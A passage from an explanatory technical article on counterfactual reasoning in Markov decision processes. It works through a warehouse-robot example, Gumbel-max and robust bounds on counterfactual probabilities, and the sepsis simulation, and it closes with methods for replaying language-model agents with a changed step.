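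In aisles one and three, Tuesday's robot got through cleanly at high speed, so it would also have done so at low speed. In aisle two it bumped the pallet, so U was somewhere between 0 and 0.10. A slow robot would have bumped it only if U was below 0.04, which has probability 0.04 ÷ 0.10 = 0.4. The chance that Tuesday's run would have been clean at slow speed is therefore

1 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

The Gumbel-max model gives the same number if we apply it to each crossing's two results, "bump" and "clean". A fast crossing ends in a bump when the noise for "bump" exceeds the noise for "clean" by more than ln(0.90 ÷ 0.10) ≈ 2.20. A slow crossing ends in a bump when the gap is more than ln(0.96 ÷ 0.04) ≈ 3.18. The gap exceeds 3.18 in 40% of the cases where it exceeds 2.20.

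Monotonicity could fail because a slow robot spends longer in the aisle, which gives somebody more time to step in front of it. A slow robot might therefore sometimes bump into something that a fast one would have missed. The figure of 0.6 would then be too low, because fewer of the slow bumps would happen in aisles where the fast robot also bumps something.

Because the noise at each step is independent, we can make the inference one step at a time and collect the results in a new model, the counterfactual MDP. It has the same states and actions as the original, but its probabilities depend on the time step:

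| Risk of a bump | Aisle 1 | Aisle 2 | Aisle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, in general | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Fast, given Tuesday's run | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Slow, in general | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Slow, given Tuesday's run | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

We can evaluate any policy on this model as we would on an ordinary MDP. Slowing down only in aisle two gives a clean run with probability 0.6, the same as slowing down throughout. Slowing down in the other two aisles gives probability 0. Since 0.6 exceeds 0.5, the PCFTL formula slow@3.P>0.5(G[0,3] clean) is true of Tuesday's run, which means that a clean run would have been more likely than not if the policy had been to slow down throughout.

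### How the answers for single runs add up

The probability of 0.6 is consistent with 0.885. We can check this by repeating the calculation for every run the fast robot might have had. Each clean crossing stays clean, and each bump has a 0.6 chance of disappearing.

| Bumps in the fast run | Probability of such a run | Chance of a clean run, had it been slow | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 1 | 0.7290 |
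| 1 | 0.243 | 0.6 | 0.1458 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.36 | 0.0097 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.216 | 0.0002 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.8847 |

The total is the interventional probability, 0.96³. Oberst and Sontag prove that this always happens:

probability under the new policy = sum over runs of (the run's probability under the nominal policy × the outcome's probability under the new policy, given the noise inferred from that run)

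The result is stated for expected reward from a given first observation, and an outcome that scores 0 or 1 is a special case. The proof relies on the fact that changing the policy doesn't change how the noise is distributed, so the new policy's expected reward is an average over the same noise. If we group the noise values by the run they produce under the nominal policy, average the new policy's reward within each group, and then average the groups in proportion to their size, we get the same expected reward.

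Subtracting each run's recorded score splits the effect of the change in the same way. Runs with exactly one bump account for 0.146 of the total effect of 0.156, or 94%. The clean runs contribute nothing, because slow driving couldn't have improved them. Averaging only over the runs with a bump gives 0.57, which overstates the effect nearly fourfold.

Any causal model that matches the MDP gives the correct total, even if it lacks stability. The models differ in how they divide that total among the runs, so getting 0.885 back confirms the arithmetic but isn't evidence that 0.6 is the right answer for Tuesday.

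### Questions that reach past the end of the record

An outcome can depend on events after the record ends, as in the earlier example of a robot with one aisle still to cross. Suppose the warehouse now adds three aisles to the round and allows at most one bump in all six. Tuesday's record covers the first three, where fast driving produced one bump and slow driving would have produced at most one. Both policies meet the requirement so far, so they look equal.

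They differ in what comes next. The counterfactual MDP handles this by using the inferred noise up to the end of the record and the original probabilities after that. The fast robot has used up its one permitted bump, so it needs three clean crossings, which have probability 0.729. The slow robot would have reached the fourth aisle with no bumps with probability 0.6 and with one bump with probability 0.4. Its chance of meeting the requirement is

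0.6 × 0.995 + 0.4 × 0.885 ≈ 0.951

The difference of 0.222 has two sources. If the recorded robot slowed down from the fourth aisle on, its chance would rise from 0.729 to 0.885, so 0.156 of the difference comes from safer driving. The remaining 0.066 comes from the better position the slow robot would have been in by the fourth aisle.

### Experiments in grid worlds

Kazemi and colleagues tested PCFTL on a 4 × 4 grid, where an agent had to reach a goal within ten steps without entering an unsafe region. Each move had a 0.1 probability of random interference. They deliberately wrote a less safe nominal policy by hand and computed the best policy to use as the intervention. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they generated 100 runs of the nominal policy, drew 20 samples of the inferred noise for the counterfactuals, and averaged the results over the runs.

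The average probability of success was clearly higher under the best policy. Switching one step later made the improvement smaller, because the nominal policy could already have made success less likely. A third test used records only two states long, so most of each imagined run came after the record ended.

This experiment shows that the method runs and gives sensible totals. It can't show that the answers for single runs are right, because it averages them over a fair sample of nominal runs. By Oberst and Sontag's result, that average should equal the interventional probability, apart from sampling error, so the best policy would have ranked first under any causal model that matched the grid.

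For their second experiment, the earlier comparison of a well-trained nominal policy with a barely trained one, they used four tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds for testing reinforcement learning, on 6 × 6 grids with runs of 50 steps. They applied the switch either at the start of the run or ten steps in, and used sequential tests to decide three statements:

| Task | Nominal policy succeeds with probability at least 0.9 | Undertrained policy would have done so | Undertrained policy would have done better |
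|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal | true | false (25 samples) | false (50 to 75) |
| Find the key, open the door, reach the goal | true | false (25) | false (50) |
| Pick up an object and bring it to the goal | true | false (25 to 50) | false (75) |
| Go to the door of a given colour | true | false (25) | false (50 to 100) |

The verdicts on the nominal policy took 75 to 125 samples, more than the others, because a good policy's success rate is close to the 0.9 threshold, while the undertrained policy's is far below it.

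The results in the last column were almost certain in advance, since a well-trained policy leaves few failed runs to improve on. The simulated worlds were also small, and the experimenters knew their rules, so the results give little evidence of how well the method would work on a system whose probabilities somebody had to estimate.

### A treatment policy that looked better than it was

Oberst and Sontag tested that harder situation in a simulation of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each simulated patient has four vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. At each step, the doctor can give or withhold antibiotics, mechanical ventilation, and drugs that raise blood pressure. A patient goes home, which scores +1, when all four signs are normal and all treatment has stopped. A patient with three or more abnormal signs dies, which scores −1. If neither happens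 within 20 steps, the score is 0. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more.

The nominal policy, which stands for the doctors, was the best one for this simulator, except that it took a different action at random 5% of the time. It had access to every variable, including diabetes. Oberst and Sontag recorded 1,000 patients under this policy and then deleted glucose and diabetes from the records. They estimated an MDP from the remaining data and computed the best policy for that MDP. As a precaution, they assumed that any treatment never tried in a given state would kill the patient, so the new policy never chose one.

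Oberst and Sontag then estimated the new policy's average score in three ways. They used weighted importance sampling on the records, simulated new patients with the estimated MDP, and generated five counterfactual runs for each recorded patient with the Gumbel-max model. All three estimates were higher for the new policy than for the doctors. But on 1,000 new patients in the real simulator, the new policy did worse than the doctors had.

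The three estimates agreed because they had the same fault. The doctors' choices depended on glucose and diabetes, which also affected survival, so the records had hidden confounding. The counterfactual estimate used the same faulty MDP as the simulated one, and the two should agree when averaged over patients, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

The counterfactual runs were useful because each one belongs to a particular patient. Oberst and Sontag sorted the 1,000 patients into nine groups by their actual outcome (died, went home or neither) and the most common outcome in their five imagined runs. About 10% of the patients had died but would, according to the model, most likely have gone home under the new policy. This is a bold claim, and a doctor can look up the charts of the patients it concerns.

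For one of these patients, the recorded and imagined runs were identical until the third time point, when the two policies first chose different treatments. All five imagined runs ended soon afterward with the patient going home. But the full chart showed that the patient's glucose was dangerously low at several of the times when the new policy would have stopped all treatment.

This exposed the error. The MDP had no information about glucose problems, which are fairly rare. In the records, patients whose other three signs were normal usually went home once treatment stopped, so the new policy learned to stop treatment whenever those three signs looked normal.

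The case is a good argument for reviewing single runs, but the review could reveal the flaw only because somebody had measured glucose. Otherwise, the chart would have looked as reassuring as the model. Oberst and Sontag also introduced the flaw themselves and knew what to look for. They didn't test how often a doctor without that knowledge would find it, or how many charts the doctor would have to review.

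### When the record stops mattering

The longer an imagined run continues, the further it may drift from the recorded one. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2024) shows that this drift can turn a counterfactual answer into an interventional one without any warning. The Gumbel-max model usually attaches its noise to the next states, and each recorded step gives information only about the noise for states that could have followed the recorded state and action. If none of those states can follow the imagined state and action, the probabilities for the next state are the same as if there were no record.

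The aisle robot shows how this happens. So far we have attached the noise to the result of each crossing, "bump" or "clean". In the ten-state model, the next state also includes the number of bumps so far. Suppose a recorded robot bumped something in aisles one and two and crossed aisle three cleanly, while the imagined slow robot has no bumps after two aisles. The recorded robot could only finish with two or three bumps and the imagined one with none or one, so they have no next state in common. The imagined robot's risk in aisle three is therefore the ordinary 0.04. Yet the record shows that aisle three was clear enough for a fast robot, and the earlier bumps did not affect that.

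The encoding also changes the answer for Tuesday. The recorded robot entered aisle three with one bump and finished with one, so it crossed cleanly. An imagined robot that enters with none can finish with one only by bumping something. The recorded crossing should therefore lower the imagined robot's risk of a bump to zero, but it makes the one-bump state slightly more likely and raises the risk from 0.04 to about 0.044. The chance of a clean run falls from 0.6 to 0.573. The error is small here, but it shows that anyone using the Gumbel-max model has to decide what to attach the noise to, and that the model's list of states may be a poor choice.

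Kazemi and colleagues deal with the problem by restricting the imagined runs. They define the record as having one-step influence on an imagined state and action if at least one next state is possible in both the recorded and the imagined run. This condition is strict enough that it can leave almost no alternative to the recorded run, so they also define k-step influence, which requires only that some path of k steps from the imagined state includes a point where the record has one-step influence. Their program removes the actions that could lead outside these limits, then searches for the best policy that uses the remaining actions, and it caps how many actions may differ from the record.

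The restriction can rule out every improvement. In a 4 × 4 grid, the recorded run had 11 steps and fell into a fatal trap at time 3. No policy did better for k up to 6, because every permitted run led back to the trap. From k = 7, the agent could reach the goal. For sepsis patients who died, improving the outcome also required a large k, because the first few treatments largely decided what happened. For a patient who was still ill at the end of the record, k = 3 was enough to find the best policy.

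In the recorded run of an epidemic model, one person out of ten was infected at the start, and the authorities did nothing for seven steps. With no limit on influence, the best single change was to vaccinate the infected person at the first step, which in this model removes them from the population and ends the epidemic. That is excellent advice, but it would be the same for any outbreak that began this way, regardless of what happened later in the recorded run.

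Under the definition of influence, any shared next state counts, however little it changes the probabilities. The aisle robot's change from 0.04 to 0.044 would qualify, even though it goes in the wrong direction. Reporting how much the counterfactual probabilities differ from the ordinary ones at each step would be more informative.

### Separating an action's effect from luck in training

Counterfactual runs can also help train a policy. Many training methods make an action more likely if the run did better than a baseline, such as the average of several simulated runs from the same state. If each run has its own luck, the comparison mixes luck with the effect of the action. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) instead uses counterfactual versions of the recorded run as the baseline, so all the runs share the same luck and much of it cancels out.

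This use doesn't require the right causal model. Kim and colleagues prove that the training signal is correct on average under any causal model that fits the MDP, provided the counterfactuals are exact for that model. The choice of model affects only how noisy the signal is. The method reduces noise when luck affects all actions similarly, but it may not when an action's effect depends heavily on luck.

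They tested it on a browser game in which a dinosaur has to jump over or duck under randomly placed obstacles. Over 15 training runs, policies trained with exact counterfactuals hit 3.3% of obstacles on average, compared with 7.3% for policies trained with independent simulations. With learned models in place of the real game, the figures were 3.8% and 7.9%. The results for independent simulations had a spread of about 14 percentage points across training runs, so a few failed runs may account for much of the gap.

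## Bounding the answer when several causal models fit the same data

The figure of 0.6 for Tuesday's run depends on the bump equation, which the risks of 0.10 and 0.04 don't determine. When exact knowledge of an MDP doesn't settle a question about a recorded run, the best available answer is often a range that covers the answers from every causal model that fits the probabilities.

### The same probabilities, three different answers

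In Oberst and Sontag's four-state example, the observed outcome is state 2. The probabilities of states 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20 under the action taken, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 under the other action. A causal model that lays these probabilities end to end on a line in that order gives state 3 as the outcome under the other action.

Swapping the last two states gives the order 1, 2, 4, 3. State 2 still occupies the stretch from 0.25 to 0.5 under the recorded action, but state 4 covers that whole stretch under the other action, so the answer is state 4. If the order is instead 2, 1, 3, 4, state 2 occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.25 under both actions, so nothing would have changed.

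All three mechanisms give exactly the right probabilities for both actions, so no experiment could distinguish them. Yet each gives a different answer with certainty.

### Tuesday's run without stability

For a single crossing, there are only four kinds of aisle. If a is the share of aisles where the robot bumps something at either speed, the known risks fix the other three shares:

| Kind of aisle | Fast robot | Slow robot | Share |
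|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous at both speeds | bump | bump | a |
| Dangerous only at high speed | bump | clean | 0.10 − a |
| Dangerous only at low speed | clean | bump | 0.04 − a |
| Safe at both speeds | clean | clean | 0.86 + a |

No share can be negative, so a lies between 0 and 0.04. The bump equation used so far sets a to 0.04, so the fast robot would hit something in every aisle where the slow robot does. If a is 0, the two robots hit things in entirely different aisles. For example, the fast robot might hit only pallets that it has no time to avoid, and the slow robot might hit only people who lose patience and cut in front of it.

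On Tuesday the fast robot bumped something in aisle two. A slow robot would have crossed that aisle cleanly with probability 1 − a ÷ 0.10, which is between 0.6 and 1. The fast robot crossed aisles one and three cleanly, and a slow robot would have crossed each of them cleanly with probability (0.86 + a) ÷ 0.90, which is between 0.956 and 1.

If the same mechanism governs all three aisles, a has one value throughout, and the chance of a clean run is

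((0.86 + a) ÷ 0.90)² × (1 − a ÷ 0.10)

This falls steadily from 0.913 at a = 0 to 0.6 at a = 0.04. So without stability, the answer of 0.6 becomes a range from 0.6 to 0.913.

If each aisle may have its own mechanism, the range is wider. The lowest value comes from setting a = 0 in aisles one and three and a = 0.04 in aisle two, which gives 0.956 × 0.6 × 0.956 ≈ 0.548. Swapping 0 and 0.04 gives the highest value, 1.

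In a warehouse where the aisles are alike, 0.548 is impossible, because it requires slow driving to have hazards of its own in aisles one and three but none in aisle two. A method that finds the worst case for each step separately and then combines the steps can't detect this contradiction. Its bounds are still valid, because the wider range contains the narrower one, but they are conservative.

A range can be enough to answer a question. The PCFTL formula slow@3.P>0.5(G[0,3] clean) is true of Tuesday's run under every mechanism, even if the mechanism differs between aisles. With a threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the formula is true under some mechanisms and false under others, so the probabilities don't determine whether it is true of the run.

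The mechanisms also differ in which runs benefit from slow driving. With a = 0.04, slow driving never spoils a run that would have been clean at high speed. With a = 0, it would have spoiled about 13% of those runs, while a run with three bumps at high speed would certainly have been clean. Under both mechanisms, the probability of a clean run at low speed averages 0.885 over all runs.

Recording more detail about the run in question can narrow the range, but recording more runs doesn't. In the earlier figures for crowding, a slow robot's risk is 0.08 in a crowded aisle and 0 in a clear one, and a fast robot's is 0.19 and 0.01. If a camera shows that aisle two was clear on Tuesday, a slow robot would certainly have crossed it cleanly. If the camera shows that the aisle was crowded, the chance that a slow robot would have crossed cleanly is between 0.58 and 1.

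### Listing every possible mechanism

Sorting the aisles into four kinds is a small case of a general method. The noise behind a crossing could take infinitely many values, since it might include the exact position of a pallet and the temperature of the floor. But a noise value matters only through the result it produces for each possible input, so we can merge values that produce the same result for every input. With finitely many inputs and results, finitely many merged values remain, and a model that uses only these is called a canonical causal model.

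Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl took this approach in 1994 for one causal diagram, where 16 noise values were enough. Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, extended it to every causal diagram whose observed variables have finitely many values. They proved that merging the noise loses no counterfactual distribution that the diagram allows. If noise variables link several observed variables, each noise variable needs as many values as there are combinations of functions for those observed variables. In one of their examples, three linked yes-or-no variables have 2, 4 and 4 possible functions, so 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 values are enough.

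We bound a counterfactual probability by finding its lowest and highest values among the canonical models that reproduce the known data. Zhang and colleagues prove that these bounds are tight, meaning that no narrower range would cover every model that fits. In general, the search involves products of unknown probabilities and can take exponentially long, so they also developed an approximate method based on sampling.

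An MDP is easier because the noise at each step affects only the next state. Each noise value then corresponds to a complete rule that gives a next state for every combination of state and action. The unknowns are the weights of these rules, and we can find the bounds with a linear programme, an optimization problem that only adds up its unknowns and never multiplies them together:

1. The weights must be at least 0 and add up to 1.
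2. For every state, action and next state, the rules that make that transition must have a total weight equal to its probability in the MDP.
3. Subject to these constraints, we minimize and then maximize the total weight of the rules that produce both the recorded transition and the imagined one. Dividing by the probability of the recorded transition gives the bounds.

For one aisle crossing, the rules are the four kinds of aisle, and the quantity in the third step is a. But the number of rules grows extremely fast. A 4 × 4 grid with four moves has 16 states and 64 combinations of state and action, so it has 16⁶⁴ rules, or about 10⁷⁷.

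### Short formulas for the bounds

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) proves that for an MDP this enormous programme always reduces to a few short formulas. The main step is to show that we can handle one state-action pair at a time. Suppose we have weights that satisfy the constraints for some pairs. To add another pair, we split each rule into several that differ only in their result for the new pair, and divide the rule's weight among them. The totals for the earlier pairs stay the same, so their constraints still hold.

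The only thing left to decide is how much two transitions overlap. Let p be the probability of the recorded transition and q the ordinary probability of the imagined one. If the imagined state and action differ from the recorded ones, then

highest counterfactual probability = the smaller of 1 and q ÷ p

lowest counterfactual probability = the larger of 0 and (p + q − 1) ÷ p

For a slow bump in aisle two, p = 0.10 and q = 0.04, which gives 0 to 0.4. For a clean slow crossing in the other aisles, p = 0.90 and q = 0.96, which gives 0.956 to 1. These are the same ranges as before. If the imagined state and action match the recorded ones, the result must match too. Ang Li and Judea Pearl published equivalent bounds in 2024 for causal models outside the MDP setting.

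The formulas give a narrower range when the recorded transition was more probable. If it had probability 0.99, the range is never wider than about 0.01, because the record rules out very little and the answer stays close to the ordinary probability. If it had probability 0.001, the range is 0 to 1 for any q between 0.001 and 0.999. This is unfortunate, since people mostly investigate runs in which something improbable happened.

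Lally and colleagues also prove that any probabilities chosen from the ranges come from some valid causal model. But the proof treats each time step separately, so it allows a different mechanism at every step. For the aisle robot, this gives a range from 0.548 to 1.

### Two assumptions that narrow the range

Wide ranges at single steps combine into even wider ones over a run. Lally and colleagues therefore add two assumptions. The first is counterfactual stability, under which a different result is possible only if its probability has grown by a larger factor than the recorded one's. The second is new, and they call it counterfactual monotonicity. It differs from the older monotonicity condition, which for the robot means that no aisle is dangerous only at low speed. The new condition has two parts:

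- The recorded result can't be less likely in the imagined step than it ordinarily is there.
- A result that could have occurred in the recorded step but didn't can't be more likely in the imagined step than it ordinarily is there.

The assumptions matter only if the recorded and imagined steps have a possible next state in common. Let p be the recorded result's probability in the recorded step, p′ its ordinary probability in the imagined step, and q′ the ordinary probability of some other result in the imagined step. The upper bounds are then:

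| Result in the imagined step | Highest probability |
|---|---|
| The recorded result | the smaller of 1 and p′ ÷ p |
| Another result, ruled out by stability | 0 |
| Another result that was possible in the recorded step | q′ |
| Another result that was impossible in the recorded step | the smaller of 1 − p′ and q′ ÷ p |

The lowest probability of a result is 1 minus the sum of the highest probabilities of all the other results, or 0 if that difference is negative. For the recorded result, the lowest probability is also at least p′.

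In the four-state example, where the record shows state 2, the formulas give these ranges for what the other action would have led to:

| | No assumptions | Stability only | Both assumptions | Gumbel-max model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.77 |
| State 3 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State 4 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.23 |

Stability rules out state 3 but does not help choose between the other two states. The Gumbel-max model's precise value of 0.77 therefore comes mostly from the choice of that model, not from stability, which is the usual reason for choosing it.

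Stability is useful because it excludes answers like state 3 and because it generalizes the older monotonicity condition, which epidemiologists already use. Oberst and Sontag mention a study that used monotonicity to estimate the effect of water sanitation in Kenya.

The case for the new condition rests on a toy MDP with three states and one action. From state 0, the agent goes to states 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. From state 1, it goes to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. In the observed step, the agent went from state 0 to state 1. Without assumptions, the probability that it would have gone to state 2 if it had started in state 1 can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the same is true for state 0. Stability doesn't narrow either range. The Gumbel-max model gives state 2 a probability of 0.65.

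Lally and colleagues argue that the record gives no reason to move from 0.6 to 0.65, because states 0 and 2 were equally likely in the recorded step and neither occurred. Their second assumption caps the probabilities at 0.4 and 0.6, and since these caps add up to 1, they are the exact probabilities. The Gumbel-max model gives a different number because the fact that neither state occurred limits how high the noise for either can be. With the noise limited in this way, the state with the higher probability occurs more often.

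The intuition is reasonable here, but it can fail badly when results differ in severity. Suppose the warehouse distinguishes crashes from scrapes:

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Scrape | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Clean | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Suppose a fast robot crashes into a pallet. The obvious guess is that a slow robot would have hit the same pallet more gently. A single number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 can represent this, with low values for badly placed pallets. The fast robot crashes when the number is below 0.04. The slow robot crashes when it is below 0.01 and scrapes the pallet when it is between 0.01 and 0.04. Given that the fast robot crashed, the slow robot would have crashed with probability 0.25, scraped the pallet with probability 0.75, and never crossed cleanly.

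This mechanism satisfies stability. But the new assumption caps the probability of a scrape at 0.03, because a scrape was possible in the recorded crossing and didn't happen. The formulas then put the probability of a clean slow crossing at 0.72 or more, when the right answer is 0. The Gumbel-max model gives 0.74, which is also wrong. With stability alone, the formulas give a range of 0 to 1, which includes the right answer but rules nothing out.

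Like the Gumbel-max model, the assumption is sensitive to how the modeller labels the states. In the ten-state model, the recorded result of Tuesday's third crossing is "finished with one bump". The assumption therefore requires a risk of at least 0.04 for an imagined robot that arrives at that crossing with no bumps, which excludes the natural answer of 0.

If we apply the assumptions to "bump" and "clean" instead, the formulas give Tuesday's run a probability of 0.6 to 0.96 rather than exactly 0.6, because they apply stability only to the recorded result. In aisle two that result is a bump, so the mechanism there may still include aisles that are dangerous only at low speed. If stability also had to hold for the clean crossings that the fast robot might have had in aisle two, the probability would again be exactly 0.6.

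The new assumption, like stability, can't be tested from data, so people who know how the system works have to decide whether to accept it. Lally and colleagues acknowledge this and give separate formulas for stability alone and for no assumptions.

They also measured how much the assumptions narrow the ranges in five simulated environments. In a grid world where moves succeed only 40% of the time, the average width fell from 0.646 to 0.552. In the sepsis simulation, it fell from 0.140 to 0.138. They conclude that the assumptions don't exclude too many causal models. But a few transitions where the assumptions are badly wrong can have little effect on an average over thousands, and the analysis of a case like the crash depends on a single recorded step.

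### Choosing a policy for the worst case

The ranges for each step together form an interval MDP, in which every transition has a lowest and highest probability instead of a single one. To find a robust policy for a recorded run, Lally and colleagues work backwards from the end. In each state, they assume the probabilities take the least favourable values within their ranges and choose the action that does best under that assumption.

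They compared these policies with ones based on the Gumbel-max model for 100 recorded runs in each environment. In the noisier grid world, the average worst-case reward was −81 for the robust policies and −230 for the Gumbel-max ones. In the sepsis simulation, the averages were 1,660 and −85. The robust policy has the best worst case by definition, but the size of the gap shows how much reward a Gumbel-max policy can lose if its causal model is wrong. The Gumbel-max policy may still be the better choice in typical cases. For a sepsis patient whose recorded run ended badly, its average reward over a sample of possible models was higher than the robust policy's.

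### When the probabilities are themselves estimates

So far the transition probabilities have been exact, but in practice somebody has to estimate them from records. Suppose the warehouse knows only that the fast risk is between 0.08 and 0.12 and the slow risk between 0.03 and 0.05. Both kinds of uncertainty then affect the chance that Tuesday's run would have been clean at slow speed:

| | Risks known exactly | Risks known within a range |
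|---|---|---|
| Original bump equation | 0.6 | 0.375 to 0.75 |
| Any mechanism, separate for each aisle | 0.548 to 1 | 0.334 to 1 |

A clean run was more likely than not under every mechanism when the risks were exact, but we can no longer conclude this when the risks are estimated, even if we are sure of the bump equation.

*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, an extension from October 2026, handles both kinds of uncertainty together. It uses a confidence interval for each transition probability and finds the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities over every MDP that fits the intervals. The bounds are again short formulas. In one case the lower-bound formula is conservative, because it adds extreme values that might not occur together in any single MDP. Computing the tight bound instead changed at most 4.4% of transitions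 in the paper's tests, and it took ten times as long in the sepsis simulation.

To be 90% confident that all the intervals are right at once, the method divides the permitted 10% error among the uncertain transitions. With 100 such transitions, each interval needs 99.9% confidence, so larger models have wider intervals. The counterfactual ranges cover every MDP within the intervals, so if the intervals contain the true MDP with 90% confidence, the ranges contain the true counterfactual probabilities with at least 90% confidence.

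This guarantee covers sampling error only. It doesn't hold if stability or monotonicity is false, or if the records have hidden confounding, which the paper leaves to future work. The method also requires knowing which transitions are possible. The experiments set a minimum probability of 0.01 for every possible transition, or 0.0001 in the sepsis simulation, which is safe only if no real transition is rarer than that.

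As a check, the paper evaluated a good policy in a grid world where moves succeed 90% of the time, using records of a worse policy. The good policy's true average reward is 333. For each of 100 recorded runs, the method gave a lowest and highest value for what the good policy would have earned. These are the averages:

| Simulated runs used to estimate the MDP | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
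|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 |
| MDP known exactly | 249 | 387 |

All the ranges contain the true value, 333, but they are so wide that this is a weak test. Extra data helps little. With 10,000 runs, the range is 215 wide, and knowing the MDP exactly would reduce that only to 138, because the remaining width comes from not knowing the causal model. In the noisier grid world, where the true value is −40, the range runs from −192 to 102 even when the MDP is known exactly, so it doesn't determine the sign.

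For this purpose the ranges are also much wider than necessary, because the method picks the worst model for each recorded run separately. With a known MDP, every causal model gives the same average, exactly 333. Similarly, averaging the aisle robot's step-by-step bounds over all fast runs gives 0.779 to 1, even though every mechanism gives 0.885. It is better to compute the average effect directly and use the bounds only for single runs.

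### The fewest changes that would have altered the outcome

After a failed run, people often want to know which actions were to blame. One way to answer is to find the fewest changes to the recorded actions that would have prevented the failure. The earlier search for the nearest safe policy is similar, but applies to future runs.

The October paper defines a minimal robust intervention, for a recorded run and a target reward, as a policy with the fewest changes to the recorded actions that still reaches the target on average under the least favourable model within the ranges. The search works backwards through the run as before, but it also tracks how many changes the policy has left. Each change lowers this count by one, and at zero the policy has to follow the record.

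If the robot slows down only in aisle two on Tuesday's run, the chance of a clean run is at least 0.6 under any mechanism. The robot then repeats the recorded fast crossings in aisles one and three, which we know were clean. Slowing down in all three aisles guarantees only 0.548, because it replaces two certain results with two that are only likely. This helps explain why robust policies tend to stay close to the record. In the noisier grid world, Lally and colleagues found that their policy departed from the recorded run only when it could guarantee a better result.

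The October paper gives an example in which the robot's target matters more. In the recorded run, an agent on a 4 × 4 grid walks into a fire on its way to a goal. If the policy may change one action, it changes the second and moves back towards the start. Most of the imagined runs then avoid the fire, but none reach the goal. If it may change two, it instead changes the action that led into the fire, and over 60% of the imagined runs reach the goal. The best pair of changes is therefore not the best single change plus another. Which action was to blame depends on whether we compare the run with a safe one or a successful one.

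This is close to what philosophers and computer scientists call actual causation. Roughly, a set of actions is an actual cause of an outcome if changing only those actions would have changed the outcome, and changing any smaller part of the set would not have been enough. Applying that definition requires knowing the exact causal model and noise. The robust version requires neither, but its result is weaker because some of the imagined runs can fail even when the target is reached on average.

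The search can also explain a success by looking for the fewest changes to the agent's actions that would have brought the reward below the target even under the most favourable model. The success depended on the actions it changes.

The paper compared its policies with Gumbel-max ones, estimating the MDP for both from 100,000 simulated runs. These are the average worst-case rewards over 100 recorded runs, when the policies could change all but one of the recorded actions:

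| Environment | Robust policy, exact MDP | Robust policy, estimated MDP | Gumbel-max policy, estimated MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, moves succeed 90% of the time | 283 | 283 | 227 |
| Grid world, moves succeed 40% of the time | −21 | −22 | −57 |
| Frozen lake with holes | 35 | 35 | −5 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | −11 | −25 | −78 |

Estimating the MDP worsened the robust policies very little, but the estimate used 100,000 recorded runs of a 16-square grid, and few real systems have that much data relative to their size. The Gumbel-max approach also often gave too few changes, particularly in the first grid world and the aircraft task. An investigator who relied on it might conclude that one different action would have prevented a failure when, under other causal models that fit the same data, it would not have.

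The comparison favours the robust method because it scores every policy by the worst case over models that satisfy monotonicity. The toy MDP shows that the Gumbel-max model isn't always among them. The results are good evidence that a conclusion can depend on choosing the Gumbel-max model, but they don't show that the model is wrong for any particular system. For a single run, it seems best to compute the range with and without assuming monotonicity, and to rely on the narrower range only if somebody who knows the system can defend that assumption.

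## Re-running language-model agents with a changed step, prompt or model

Nobody can write down the transition probabilities of a language-model agent that handles refunds or repairs software, so the calculations for small MDPs don't apply to it directly. But such an agent often works inside software that we can reset to its state before a particular step. We can then change that step, the prompt or the model, and let the agent continue.

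### What the policy consists of

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads the conversation so far and writes an action, such as a tool call, and the tool's output is added to the conversation. The agent's policy includes the model's weights, the system prompt (the standing instructions), the available tools, the rules for storing and shortening memory, and the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model chooses words. The state includes the memory's current contents, the conversation, and any files or databases the agent can change.

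The software that runs the model also affects the policy. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) restarted two models partway through their own recorded runs. Both ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next word and so should repeat its recorded actions. The larger model did so exactly in about half of the restarts. The smaller model, which used a different compressed number format, deviated from its recorded actions in more than 90% of restarts.

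Replacing one action is a much smaller change than replacing the policy from that step on. Suppose we put the aisle robot back at the start of aisle two on Tuesday, with no bumps so far. If it crosses that aisle slowly and then drives fast as usual, its chance of a clean run is 0.96 × 0.9 = 0.864. If it drives slowly from there on, the chance is 0.96² ≈ 0.922. Likewise, if we correct an agent's wrong refund once, the agent can still make the same mistake with the next customer.

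*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) defines five operations on a step: redrawing the action from the same policy, forcing a chosen action, replacing a tool's output, editing the history the agent has seen, and swapping the model from that step on. Only swapping the model changes the agent's policy for the rest of the run. The other four change what happens at that step or what is in the agent's history, and the same policy then chooses the later actions.

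### Restore, change, continue

The procedure has five steps:

1. Restore the state before the chosen step, from a saved copy or by repeating the recorded actions from the start.
2. Check that the restored state matches the original.
3. Make the change and let the agent continue to the end, many times, with fresh randomness.
4. Restore the same state again, replay the agent's original action, and let it continue equally often.
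5. Subtract the second success rate from the first and report an interval.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) calls the fourth step a placebo. We need it because restarting an agent gives it another chance to succeed, whatever we change. On Tuesday's run, a slow crossing of aisle two gives a clean run 86% of the time, but repeating the fast crossing gives one 81% of the time, so the slow crossing adds only 5.4 percentage points.

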